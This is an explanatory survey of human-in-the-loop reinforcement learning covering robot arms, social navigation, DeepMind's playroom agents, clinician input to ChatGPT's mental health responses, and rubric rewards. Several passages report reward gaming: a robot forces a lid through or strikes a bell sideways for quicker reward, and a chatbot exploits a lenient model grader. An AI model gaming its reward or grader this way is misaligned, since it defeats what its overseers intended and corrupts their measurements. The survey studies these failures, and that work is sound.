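By 2026, HIL-SERL had become the method that others tried to outperform, and several groups reported tasks on which it did badly. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) compared HIL-SERL with their own system on insertion and cable tasks. The table lists their results alongside those of ReF-HIL and *OHP-RL*.

| Study | Task | HIL-SERL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
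| Res-HIL | Insert a peg, easy version | 100% | 100% |
| Res-HIL | Insert a peg, hard version | 94% | 96% |
| Res-HIL | Route a cable and plug it in, two cameras | 0% | 88% |
| Res-HIL | The same, three cameras | 0% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Push a T-shaped block into place | 16.7% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Pick up a plug and insert it | 0% | 91.7% |
| ReF-HIL | Route two cable branches in order | 0% | 95% |
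| OHP-RL | Press a bell | 98% | 100% |
| OHP-RL | Push a ball | 36% | 70% |
| OHP-RL | Move a sandbag | 16% | 68% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study's 100% on every task. One difference is training time, and a method that needs two hours will look hopeless if it is stopped after 20 minutes. Iavorskaia and colleagues stopped after 20 minutes on the easy peg and 45 minutes on everything else, whereas the original timing belt took six hours. On real robots, Teegavarapu and colleagues generally allowed up to 10,000 steps, while most tasks in the original study used between 18,000 and 50,000 and the timing belt used 108,000.

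Results also differ between laboratories. In ReF-HIL's tests, HIL-SERL scored only 6.7% on fitting a gear, and HG-DAgger beat it on all five tasks, the reverse of the original result. Yet Iavorskaia and colleagues got HIL-SERL to insert pegs almost perfectly in under an hour. The lowest scores in the ReF-HIL study may therefore reflect the setup as much as the algorithm. Each group was also comparing its own method with a rival's.

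The failures on cables are more convincing. Two groups found that HIL-SERL never completed a cable task. In both cases, the robot had to finish one stage before starting the next and received a reward only at the end, which gave it little information about which early movements helped. Luo, Xu and colleagues had doubted whether their method would extend to much longer tasks.

Many newer systems avoid the problem by not starting from scratch. Res-HIL and HiL-ResRL both begin with a policy that already imitates people fairly well, freeze it, and train a small second network to adjust its movements. In this approach, called *residual* learning, the starting policy can already do roughly the whole task, so practice and corrections go into fixing the parts it gets wrong. The robot may be somewhat slower as a result. On the three insertion tasks, HIL-SERL was the fastest, taking 2.0 to 2.7 seconds,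 against 2.7 to 6.0 for Res-HIL.

### What a correction cannot change

One of those fast times was partly the result of breaking the task's rules. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' third insertion task, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge first and then the other, because forcing it through could damage the parts. HIL-SERL put the lid in place every time, but in 16% of trials it did not follow the order or pushed the lid through.

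The design of HIL-SERL allows this. Corrections affect which movements the robot experiences and how often it trains on them, but success is defined only by the classifier. An operator can repeatedly return the robot to the proper order, and the robot will learn that this order works. But if pushing the lid straight through earns the same reward sooner, it is still the better action, because the algorithm judges actions only by reward. If the classifier had rejected such insertions, the robot would have had a reason to avoid them.

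*OHP-RL* describes a similar difficulty with the bell. The robot should approach the bell from above, since a blow from the side can tip it over, and operators took over whenever the robot approached at a dangerous angle. A policy trained without using those takeovers as preferences often moved sideways near the bell, because this led to quick contact.

Live correction alone may not make a robot considerate. A hospital robot trained this way, but rewarded only for deliveries, could accept a nurse's steering on every trip and still learn to cut past patients once she stopped. To prevent this, her corrections would have to change what the robot is rewarded for, as well as the experience it learns from.

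### Weighing imperfect help

OHP-RL changes the robot's aim by adding a second pressure on the policy. Each takeover becomes a comparison between the person's action and the one the robot had proposed, and training pulls the policy towards the first and away from the second. The strength of the pull depends on whether the person's advice is still worth taking. The target strength is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(person's action) − Q(robot's current action)]))

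If the person's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's current choice is worth 0.3, β is 0.62. If the robot later finds an action worth 0.9 and the old correction is worth 0.6, β falls to 0.43. In states where nobody has stepped in, training pushes the strength towards zero.

The formula fades old advice only gently, and this fading may not be its most important part. On the bell task, a fixed guidance strength of 0.5 everywhere gave 76% success, compared with 100% for the full method. A version that aimed for 0.5 where people had intervened and zero elsewhere also reached 100%, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Limiting guidance to situations like those where people intervened seems to have mattered more than judging each correction.

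Vague help also reduced OHP-RL's success rate less than that of SiLRI, a method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* that relies more on imitating corrections. In one test, the operators moved the robot away from danger without bringing it closer to finishing the task. Success at moving the sandbag fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SiLRI.

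People's corrections can be precise in one direction and loose in another, so *BEE* learns how consistent they are in each dimension of movement. Suppose operators who correct a charging plug always bring it to the same height, within 1 millimetre, but vary by 10 millimetres from side to side. The method divides each deviation by the usual spread and squares the result. A robot that is 5 millimetres too high gets a penalty of (5/1)² = 25, but one that is 5 millimetres to the side gets only (5/10)² = 0.25. The robot therefore has to match people closely only in the dimensions where they agree, which leaves it free to improve on them in the others. With this method, robots succeeded in 91% of trials across four tasks, against 57.5% for an earlier method that doesn't make this distinction. The tests did not include HIL-SERL.

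ReF-HIL draws a boundary instead, which its researchers call a *human action fence*. One network learns which actions people tend to take in each state, and another supplies a reference action learned from successful human runs. Inside the fence, the robot can choose whatever has the highest value, without any penalty for departing from the human example. Outside it, the algorithm sets an action's value to

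value of the reference action − cost of one step − (distance from the reference action)²

so an action unlike anything people do can never look better than the human way. This prevents the Q-function from chasing wild overestimates, much as the KL penalty restrains a chatbot. The fence helped on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, fitting a gear, the robot did better without it, and Luo, Wang and colleagues suggest that it can get in the way when a task needs only small adjustments.

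They also tested a version that had to stay close to the reference action even inside the fence. After about 70 minutes on the cable task, it succeeded 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the version free to depart from the reference action. Each version was trained only once, but the comparison is direct evidence that copying people can hold a robot back.

Res-HIL seems to suggest the opposite. It trains its second network to reproduce the operator's corrections, and without that imitation its success on the easy peg fell from 100% to 20%. It also deducts a little reward from the three steps before a takeover (0.018, 0.03 and then 0.05, compared with a reward of 10 for success). Without these penalties, the robot reached 92% success in 30 minutes, whereas the full system reached 100% in eight.

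The difference may come from the supervisors. Iavorskaia and colleagues used one fixed rule for when to step in and when to let go, so their corrections were probably more consistent than those of eight different participants. In simulation, Teegavarapu and colleagues varied the quality of the corrections. Imitation was competitive when the corrections were perfect, but their own method, Q-OIL, performed better when they were imperfect. Q-OIL adds a fixed bonus to every corrected step and gives only a little weight to imitating the person. As takeovers become rarer, the training data contains fewer bonuses, and the task reward again becomes the main learning signal.

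Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials after 17 takeovers on a task where a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. A version without the bonus never completed the task, despite 36 takeovers. An engineer who trusts the operator can therefore have the robot copy the operator more, but first has to check that the trust is justified.

### Replacing the supervisor

HIL-SERL's success classifier already automates one part of the supervisor's job, and UniIntervene++ hands the takeovers to a second learning agent as well.

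Any such substitute needs a rule for when to step in, and the study of eight supervisors suggests one. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that checks how much the robot's position has improved over the last few steps. It steps in with one probability if the improvement is below a threshold and with another if it isn't. To mimic human clumsiness, they took its corrections from a half-trained policy that succeeds only 50% to 70% of the time.

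The simulated supervisor is weak at predicting individual takeovers. On data it had not seen, it caught 61% of the moments when people were in control, but only 17.5% of its alarms were right, compared with 8% for random alarms at the human rate. It did much better as a substitute for people in testing algorithms. When four people supervised six learning methods on two tasks, the methods ranked in the same order as they had with the simulated supervisor. A simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions, as earlier researchers had assumed people do, produced a different order and made HG-DAgger look better than it did with people. Many published comparisons rely on simulated supervisors, so some of their rankings may not hold with real people. However, this test was small, and the group that built the simulator also built the method that came first.

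Some of the human's work is harder to automate. Liu and colleagues had a person judge whether each attempt at the plug task had succeeded, because the camera could not show whether the pins were fully in. Operators have more to do in ReF-HIL than in HIL-SERL, because they also mark positions from which the robot cannot recover.

The simulated supervisor also measures progress with a value function trained only on the task reward. It would step in when a robot stalled, but not when a robot was finishing the job quickly in a way that people nearby disliked.

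## Agents that share a space with people

A success classifier like HIL-SERL's can detect from a camera image whether a memory card is fully seated, but no single image shows whether a robot passed someone considerately. Researchers in robot navigation have therefore taken their standards for considerate movement from behavioural experiments, a table of distances, and people's choices between clips.

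### A discomfort term from experiments

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, trained a simulated walking agent whose reward includes the discomfort it causes. The agent moves 45 centimetres at a time, and each step earns

r = progress − 1 − 0.5 × discomfort

Progress is the distance gained towards the goal, measured in steps, and the 1 stands for the energy a step takes. Reaching the goal earns 500, while leaving the area or running out of time costs 500. (The published formula has a plus sign before the discomfort term. This is evidently a slip, since it would reward the agent for crowding people.)

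A step straight towards the goal receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, so without discounting, the first two terms add up to minus the number of wasted steps over a whole trip. Giving people room wastes very little if the agent starts moving aside early. Moving a metre to the side by the halfway point of a nine-metre walk adds 22 centimetres, or about half a step.

For each person nearby, the formula for discomfort starts from

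F = I(agent) × I(person) / d²

where d is the distance between them. Each I has a fixed part, a part for the width of the body, and a part that grows as one of them turns to face the other. Dividing F by 10.18 and capping the result at 1 gives the discomfort, which the agent adds up over everyone present. All these constants come from earlier behavioural experiments by some of the same researchers. With them, crossing half a metre in front of someone costs the agent about 0.32 per step, and crossing behind the person's back costs about 0.22. Moving out to a metre in front reduces the cost to 0.08.

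In 42 scenes with one person standing in the way, the full agent crossed in front of the person 5 times, while the agent without the facing term did so 23 times.

To find out how this felt, Kou and colleagues put virtual-reality headsets on 30 university students and staff aged 18 to 29. In each of 50 scenes, the participant stood in the place of one of the people while an agent walked past with audible footsteps. Each scene had three versions, one with a path planned by RLSLM and two with paths from older rule-based planners. On a scale from 1 to 5, RLSLM's paths scored 4.21 on average, 1.12 points above the better of the other two.

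That gap is large, and with 30 people each rating about 150 paths, it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is less certain, because neither rival was a learning agent and nobody rated RLSLM with the discomfort term switched off. The top score also meant a path was both considerate and rational, so a sensible route could gain points without being more comfortable. The participants stood still and the agent followed precomputed paths, so neither had to respond to the other, as people constantly do in a corridor.

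The researchers derived the shape of the discomfort field from experiments, but chose its weight of 0.5 themselves. At 0 the agent took the shortest path, and at 2.0 it made detours the researchers considered overly cautious. Representatives rather than experts should choose the weight, because it sets how much delay to accept for other people's comfort.

### A table of distances

Engineers can also specify the distances by hand instead of running experiments to find them. In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) started from proxemics, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory that people keep intimate, personal, social and public zones around themselves. They gave each zone a bell curve with a radius, a spread and a weight, and added up the four curves. With their settings, a person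 contributes a penalty of 0.49 at 30 centimetres, 0.22 at one metre and 0.06 at two metres.

The robot's social reward depends on how this cost changes:

r = −15 × (C now − C one step ago)

C is a weighted average of the cost in the space around the robot, scaled to stay below 1. The robot loses points as it approaches people and regains them as it moves away. With their discount factor of 0.99, points regained ten steps later still offset 90% of the penalty, so a close pass lowers the total reward only slightly. The term is nearly potential-based shaping, so it should hardly change which policy is best. The task reward already deducted 10 for a collision, and much of the benefit may come from the robot learning sooner how to avoid one.

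The benefit was still substantial in a simulated corridor with 15 people, where one robot's average closest distance to a person rose from 16 to 67 centimetres. The time it spent within 45 centimetres of someone fell from 10.9% to 5.5%, while its trips took a second longer. But the robot still collided with someone on 23% of trips, and the researchers computed the social measures only for successful trips. The study had no human participants, and the researchers leave testing people's preferences to future work.

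Soualhi and colleagues also tried zones aligned with each person's walking direction. In a crossing scene, the robot spent 11.7% of its time within 45 centimetres of people with these zones, compared with 6.6% with round zones. This seems to conflict with RLSLM, where sensitivity to direction kept the agent from cutting across in front of people. The results probably differ because the people in RLSLM stood still, while those in Soualhi and colleagues' study often changed direction. The researchers think these changes made the penalty jump, which made it harder for the robot to learn from.

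Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, object to distance rules more generally, because these rules treat people as moving points and ignore body language. A pedestrian's hips and gait can show that she is about to turn before her position does. Their planner learns from recorded routes instead of a reward, with people's skeletal poses as an extra input during training.

### Asking people which path they prefer

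People don't need to write a norm down if they can recognise it. In *NaviSTAR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), more than ten supervisors made 5,000 choices between pairs of path segments from the robot's replay buffer. A reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the robot trained on the model's scores. Because the supervisors judged the robot's own practice, they were more directly involved in its training than the people in the previous two studies.

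Eight people, seven of them men, then walked around a real robot without knowing which version was controlling it. The researchers combined their answers to questions about comfort and naturalness into a score from 20 to 100.

| | Handcrafted reward | Reward learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Older network | 80 | 89 |
| NaviSTAR's network | 86 | 93 |

The versions trained on preferences did better with both networks. The 7-point gain with the newer network is about a third of a point on each five-point scale, based on ratings from eight people. Those versions also used a different learning algorithm. The evidence for learned preferences is therefore encouraging, but weaker than the evidence favoring RLSLM's paths over those of the older planners.

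| | RLSLM | Proxemics reward | NaviSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the norm | Behavioural experiments | Hall's zones, with weights set by hand | Supervisors' choices |
| Who judged the conduct | 30 people in virtual reality | Nobody; distances in simulation | 8 people with a real robot |
| How to adapt it to a new place | Repeat the experiments or change the weight | Edit the table | Collect new choices |

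A hospital could quickly inspect the proxemics table and dispute any number in it. NaviSTAR's reward model can learn habits that nobody thought to list, such as which side to pass on, but the hospital could not easily find out which ones it had learned. The reward model also depends on what its supervisors could see. NaviSTAR's simulator shows people and the robot as circles from above, and a gap that looks generous to a supervisor may feel tight to someone standing beside the robot. Kou and colleagues used virtual reality partly because they doubted judgments made from a third-person viewpoint.

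Researchers can train a reward model on preferences from a program instead of from human supervisors. In Chen, Fu and colleagues' *SPLC* (2026), the program compares two path segments and prefers the one without a collision. If both or neither collided, it prefers the one that made more progress towards the goal. The time the robot spent dangerously close to people can only weaken this preference, lowering the label from 70% to no less than 60%. The program can therefore never prefer a slower, more considerate segment to a faster one that crowds someone without touching them.

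These automatic labels are called social preferences, although no person expressed them. In 500 simulated trips, robots trained on them succeeded more often than robots trained on human labels, by 95% to 93%, 95% to 83%, and 91% to 62%, depending on the learning algorithm. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the subjectivity of human raters. But they measured arrivals, collisions and time, which are close to what their program rewards, so the comparison can't show which robot people would rather meet.

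### The playroom agents

Getting on with people takes more than keeping a polite distance. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a virtual playhouse where two players could walk about, carry toys and chat. One player, the *setter*, made up tasks and questions for the other, the *solver*, to carry out or answer. Agents first learned to imitate human solvers, then played five-minute episodes with human setters. In some episodes a second person watched, took over when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed back control.

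Raters went through the recordings and marked moments when the solver had made progress or gone wrong. If the setter had asked the solver to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters would give positive marks when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom and put the duck on the shelf. They would give negative marks for picking up the wrong toy, knocking things over or saying something irrelevant. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes.

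They chose marks because whole episodes were too different to compare. One might involve a duck and a shelf, and the next a question about the colour of a bed. Moments within an episode are easier to compare, so the researchers treated a positive mark between two moments as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark as a preference for the earlier. A reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula to learn a utility, U, for each moment.

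The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so, as with potential-based shaping, it gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it. The researchers also trained agents with a model that predicted the marks themselves, using its predictions directly as reward. These agents did better than agents trained only by imitation, but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in U.

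Because training with live partners would have taken too long, the simulator recreated rooms from earlier episodes and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter cannot answer a clarifying question, so the agents had little chance to learn two-way conversation.

People who interacted live with the final agents judged 89% of the interactions successful. This was 93% of the success rate of people in the same role, and clearly higher than the rate for agents trained by imitation alone. The agents also finished sooner. The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions.

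Another comparison shows more directly why people's judgments mattered. The researchers trained some agents on hand-coded rewards for six simple tasks, such as putting one object next to another. These agents did well on the coded tests but badly on requests that people made up. A program could check whether two objects were close together, but it couldn't cover the many things a person might ask for.

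### Repeating the cycle

Most of the raters had finished before the reinforcement learning began, so they were outside the loop in the narrower sense. The researchers brought them in for one task, building towers. People asked the imitation agent for towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the results, and a new agent trained on the updated reward model. The new agent then went through another 66,000 episodes with people, and the process began again. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

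| Solver | Towers built successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 28% |
| After one round of feedback | 57% |
| After two rounds | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The second round added 15 percentage points, but it also more than doubled the data. The researchers did not collect the same number of extra episodes from the original agent for comparison, so the gain could come from having more marks as well as from marking the agent's latest mistakes. Fresh feedback should help, as it did with Christiano and colleagues' agents.

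Across the whole project, hundreds of people spent a total of more than 25 years interacting with the agents. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes a later project that extended the aim of following free-form instructions to many 3D environments, including commercial video games.

It is less clear how far the marks taught agents to behave well towards their partners. Raters judged progress towards what the setter had asked for. They penalised some rudeness, such as ignoring a question, but a solver that barged past its partner on the way to the duck could still earn full marks. The raters also watched from the solver's viewpoint, so they might not notice that the partner was annoyed. Abramson and colleagues add that people tend to judge moment by moment. An agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that is usually a mistake, even when it is the only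 way to reach the goal.

### Acceptable to whom?

Most research on social navigation doesn't ask people for their views. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, found that 65% reported how often the robot reached its goal. Only 30% reported how far it stayed from people, 27% used a measure of comfort or intrusion, and 1.9% measured how natural its movement was. Comfort is usually calculated from distances, such as by counting how often the robot came too close. Even NaviSTAR, which learned its reward from people, was scored in simulation using a fixed discomfort threshold of 45 centimetres. The survey found no standard set of social measures, so it's hard to compare robots across studies.

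A fixed distance threshold works poorly because comfortable distances vary from place to place. Hall himself thought they differed between cultures. They also differ between settings, since a gap that suits a hospital corridor would be impossible in the hospital's lift. None of the participant studies here tested whether its results carry over to another culture or setting. RLSLM's raters were all under 30, and a patient on crutches may well want more room than they did.

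The encounters were also short. A robot passes someone in a few seconds, and a playroom episode lasted five minutes. A visitor who likes how a robot went around her might feel differently after living with it for a month. Staff who meet it 50 times a day might stop noticing it or come to resent every small delay. These studies support the claim that agents can learn to cause less discomfort in a single pass and to do more of what a partner asks in a single session.

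Other navigation projects besides NaviSTAR also learn from people's preferences. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) applies them to long routes along pavements, and *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) cites two more systems: HALO, which learns a reward offline from human preferences, and SRLM, which its developers describe as human-in-the-loop. Such projects are still uncommon, and a system can learn from stored preferences without keeping anyone in the loop. More often, people take part only at the end, as raters, or not at all.

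By contrast, Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, found that most of the studies they reviewed of robots that talk, play or teach had people give rewards or guidance during learning. Their survey covered only physical robots and real interaction with people, which exaggerates the contrast, but there is also a practical reason for it. A robot can recover from telling a bad joke during training, but it may hit someone if it misjudges a gap. Chen and colleagues give this danger, along with the cost, as a reason to train on stored data.

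When a robot passes someone, that person is probably the best judge of how well it did so, but they are busy walking and have no device for giving feedback. Researchers have built robots that weigh advice from passers-by, but in the RLSLM and NaviSTAR tests, the people who shared the robot's path gave their opinions only after it had finished learning.

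## Clinicians who guide a chatbot

Developers have asked clinicians what a good chatbot reply looks like, because users in a mental health crisis may be unable to judge how well a chatbot treated them. A person in a manic episode, for example, may prefer the reply that shares their excitement.

### OpenAI's update of October 2025

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 of the nearly 300 physicians and psychologists in the company's network worked on the update. They wrote ideal answers to mental health prompts, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of responses from different models, or advised on the general approach.

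OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to good and bad conduct in three kinds of conversation. Outside experts reviewed its definitions.

If a user shows signs of psychosis or mania, the model should respond kindly without affirming the delusion. In OpenAI's example, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT acknowledges the user's fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests a calming exercise and people to call. If a user may be thinking of suicide or self-harm, the model should detect indirect signs and point to crisis lines. The third guide covers emotional reliance, where someone becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of other relationships. If a user would rather talk to ChatGPT than to people, the model should thank them and encourage them to keep in touch with others.

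OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported the following February, that would be about 1.35 million people.

### How much the replies improved

OpenAI measured the change in three ways.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
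|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings: undesired answers compared with GPT-4o | 39% fewer (n=677) | 52% fewer (n=630) | 42% fewer (n=507) |
| Automated tests: answers that follow the guides, previous GPT-5 → new | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Estimate from real conversations: answers that fall short of the guides | 65% fewer | 65% fewer | About 80% fewer |

The clinicians' figures are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. If GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering its users, gave undesired answers half the time, a 39% reduction would still leave the new model giving them about 30% of the time. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so neither model's rate would describe ordinary use.

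The automated scores imply much bigger improvements, with undesired answers falling by 89%, 61% and 94%. These scores compare the new model with the previous GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o, so the two sets of figures need not match. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model graded the answers, and the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Testing on such cases exaggerates progress. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although neither is better.

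The estimates from real conversations are closest to what users experienced. But besides changing the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to both the new model and additional safeguards.

All three measures improved in all three areas, so the replies almost certainly got better by OpenAI's standards, though it is hard to say by how much. The updated model was slightly worse at short factual questions, answering 44% correctly instead of 46%.

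### What the clinicians' work did in training

OpenAI has not disclosed at which stage of training it used the clinicians' work. It says only that it "post-trained" the model, meaning it trained the model further after the model had learned to predict text. OpenAI may have used each of the clinicians' contributions to train the model or only to test it.

| Contribution | If it entered training | If it did not |
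|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | Demonstrations for the model to imitate | Examples for checking the model's answers |
| Ratings of responses | Preference data for a reward model | A measure of the finished model |
| Advice on the guides | Instructions for a model grader whose scores serve as reward | Categories for counting failures |

OpenAI says the guides help it teach the model and track its performance, so clinicians' advice on the guides probably reached training in some form. But the company wrote the guides itself and has not explained what happened when a clinician objected to one. The clinicians were in the loop in the narrower sense if their judgments of the model's answers changed its later training, which is plausible because OpenAI describes a repeated cycle of measuring and improving.

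It is also unclear how much the clinicians contributed to the improvement. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained in the same way on guides and answers that its staff wrote without clinical help, and it reported no such comparison.

### The case through 2026

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI included mental health and emotional reliance in its standard tests before each release. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that the company named these categories but gave almost no detail about what the tests contained.

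In February 2026, a California court combined several mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported this alongside plans for tests that simulate long conversations and a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified if they may need support.

OpenAI was more specific about the experts' role in its next major change, the introduction of *safety summaries*. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier conversation to draw on, and how long the model should consider the note. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within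 long conversations and by 39% across separate ones, but the company again gave no starting rates.

In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published an independent test of 77 model versions from several developers. More than 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for, and automated judges scored over 50,000 conversations with simulated users. Older models, including GPT-4o, reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own death.

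This supports OpenAI's claim of progress with evidence that OpenAI did not produce, although the company supplied data and access. It does not show that OpenAI's clinicians caused the improvement, because other developers' models improved too. The older models were also available only through the API, without the safeguards of the consumer apps.

A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented a public test developed with more than 80 licensed experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations; just over half are not acute and 28% are emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The test makes OpenAI's standards much easier to inspect, but the company still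 designed it, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Other researchers have fully documented how to train a model with a list of criteria like this. Much of their work starts from HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped create the test.

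Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have not slept for four nights and have discovered a secret mission to save the world. A physician writes four criteria for the chatbot's next reply.

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Urges the user to get medical help today | 7 | Yes |
| Asks whether anyone is with them | 5 | No |
| Stays calm and kind | 3 | Yes |
| Treats the mission as real | −4 | Yes |

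The score is the total of the points earned and any penalties, divided by all the positive points available:

(7 + 3 − 4) / (7 + 5 + 3) = 6/15 = 0.4

A total below zero counts as zero. Training can then use the score as a reward, usually with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same message, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm calculates

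advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes three more replies. The first is kind but does nothing else, so it scores 3/15 = 0.2. The second urges medical help and is kind without playing along with the mission, so it scores 10/15 = 0.67. The third is curt but urges medical help and asks who is there, so it scores 12/15 = 0.8. The average of all four scores is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.23. The original reply has an advantage of −0.5, and the other three have −1.4, +0.6 and +1.2. Training makes the two replies above the average more likely and the two below it less likely.

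In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and evaluated it on another 1,000, changing only the feedback the model learned from.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
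| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote unaided | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the last three rows, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up points.

Imitating the experts' answers worked worst, much as copying an operator limited how well robot arms performed. The physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model wrote from good answers, even though the test used physicians' criteria. The 1.1-point gap is small and may be due to chance, but the result suggests that experts need not write every criterion themselves.

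Experts may be most useful for anticipating mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the penalties from a set of model-written rubrics did not change the score. They suspected the model had written poor penalties, because predicting what will go wrong often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

### Making expert time go further

Writing a rubric for every conversation takes physicians a lot of time, so later researchers have looked for ways to reduce the work. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects the criteria relevant to each conversation from a reusable set. Models trained this way did about as well on HealthBench as models trained on its individual rubrics, and better than models trained on rubrics written by another model.

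Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, asked far less of experts. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, wanted to train a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria and checked a model grader against expert judgments they had held back before using the rubric as part of the reward.

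Part of the benefit came from giving partial credit. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of replies with identical scores, because every advantage is zero. If a reply can only pass or fail, and the model succeeds 10% of the time, all eight replies in a group fail with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. In the researchers' tests, only 6.5% of groups had any variation in score under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under their partial-credit reward. The right document then appeared in the top three results up to 6% more often. However, they tested the method on a public set of general questions, and the reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, so the experiment shows the value of partial credit more clearly than the value of financial expertise.

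In most of this work, the experts finish their work before training starts, so they are not in the loop. *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the physicians' criteria and points from HealthBench, but physicians would be in the loop only if they helped make the changes.

A model could also learn little from HealthBench about the emergencies that OpenAI's update addressed. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified only 332 mental health conversations among the benchmark's 5,000. About 15 of these (4.5%) concerned a suicidal crisis and about 3 (0.9%) concerned psychosis.

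### When a model does the grading

Physicians write the grading criteria, but a language model usually applies them. The model being trained can exploit this grader's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a weak grader and a strong one, and had three leading models recheck the results. During training, they measured the share of newly credited criteria for which all three checkers rejected the credit. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The model's HealthBench score peaked early under the weak grader and then lost a quarter of its gain, but kept rising under the strong grader.

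The most common mistake was giving credit to a reply that met only half of a criterion. In the example above, a lenient grader might award 7 points to a reply that mentions doctors but doesn't convey that the user should see one today.

The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used to give rewards in training and, in their main comparison, to score the finished models. Some of their gains may therefore come from lenient grading.

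Model graders also have particular trouble with mental health. *CounselBench* (2025), developed with 100 mental health professionals, found that model graders consistently overrated answers and missed safety problems that the experts had seen. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (2026) compared four model graders with experts across 70,000 ratings and found that the graders inflated scores. They were reliable on how informative an answer was, less precise about empathy, and sometimes unreliable about safety.

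The best argument for using models as graders is that human graders are inconsistent too. Mahmoud and colleagues' three checkers agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found that a model grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases. A strong model grader is therefore reasonable for checking criteria such as whether a reply gives a crisis number. For empathy and safety, developers need clinicians to check samples throughout training, for the same reason that reward models need fresh comparisons.

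### Higher scores and worse answers

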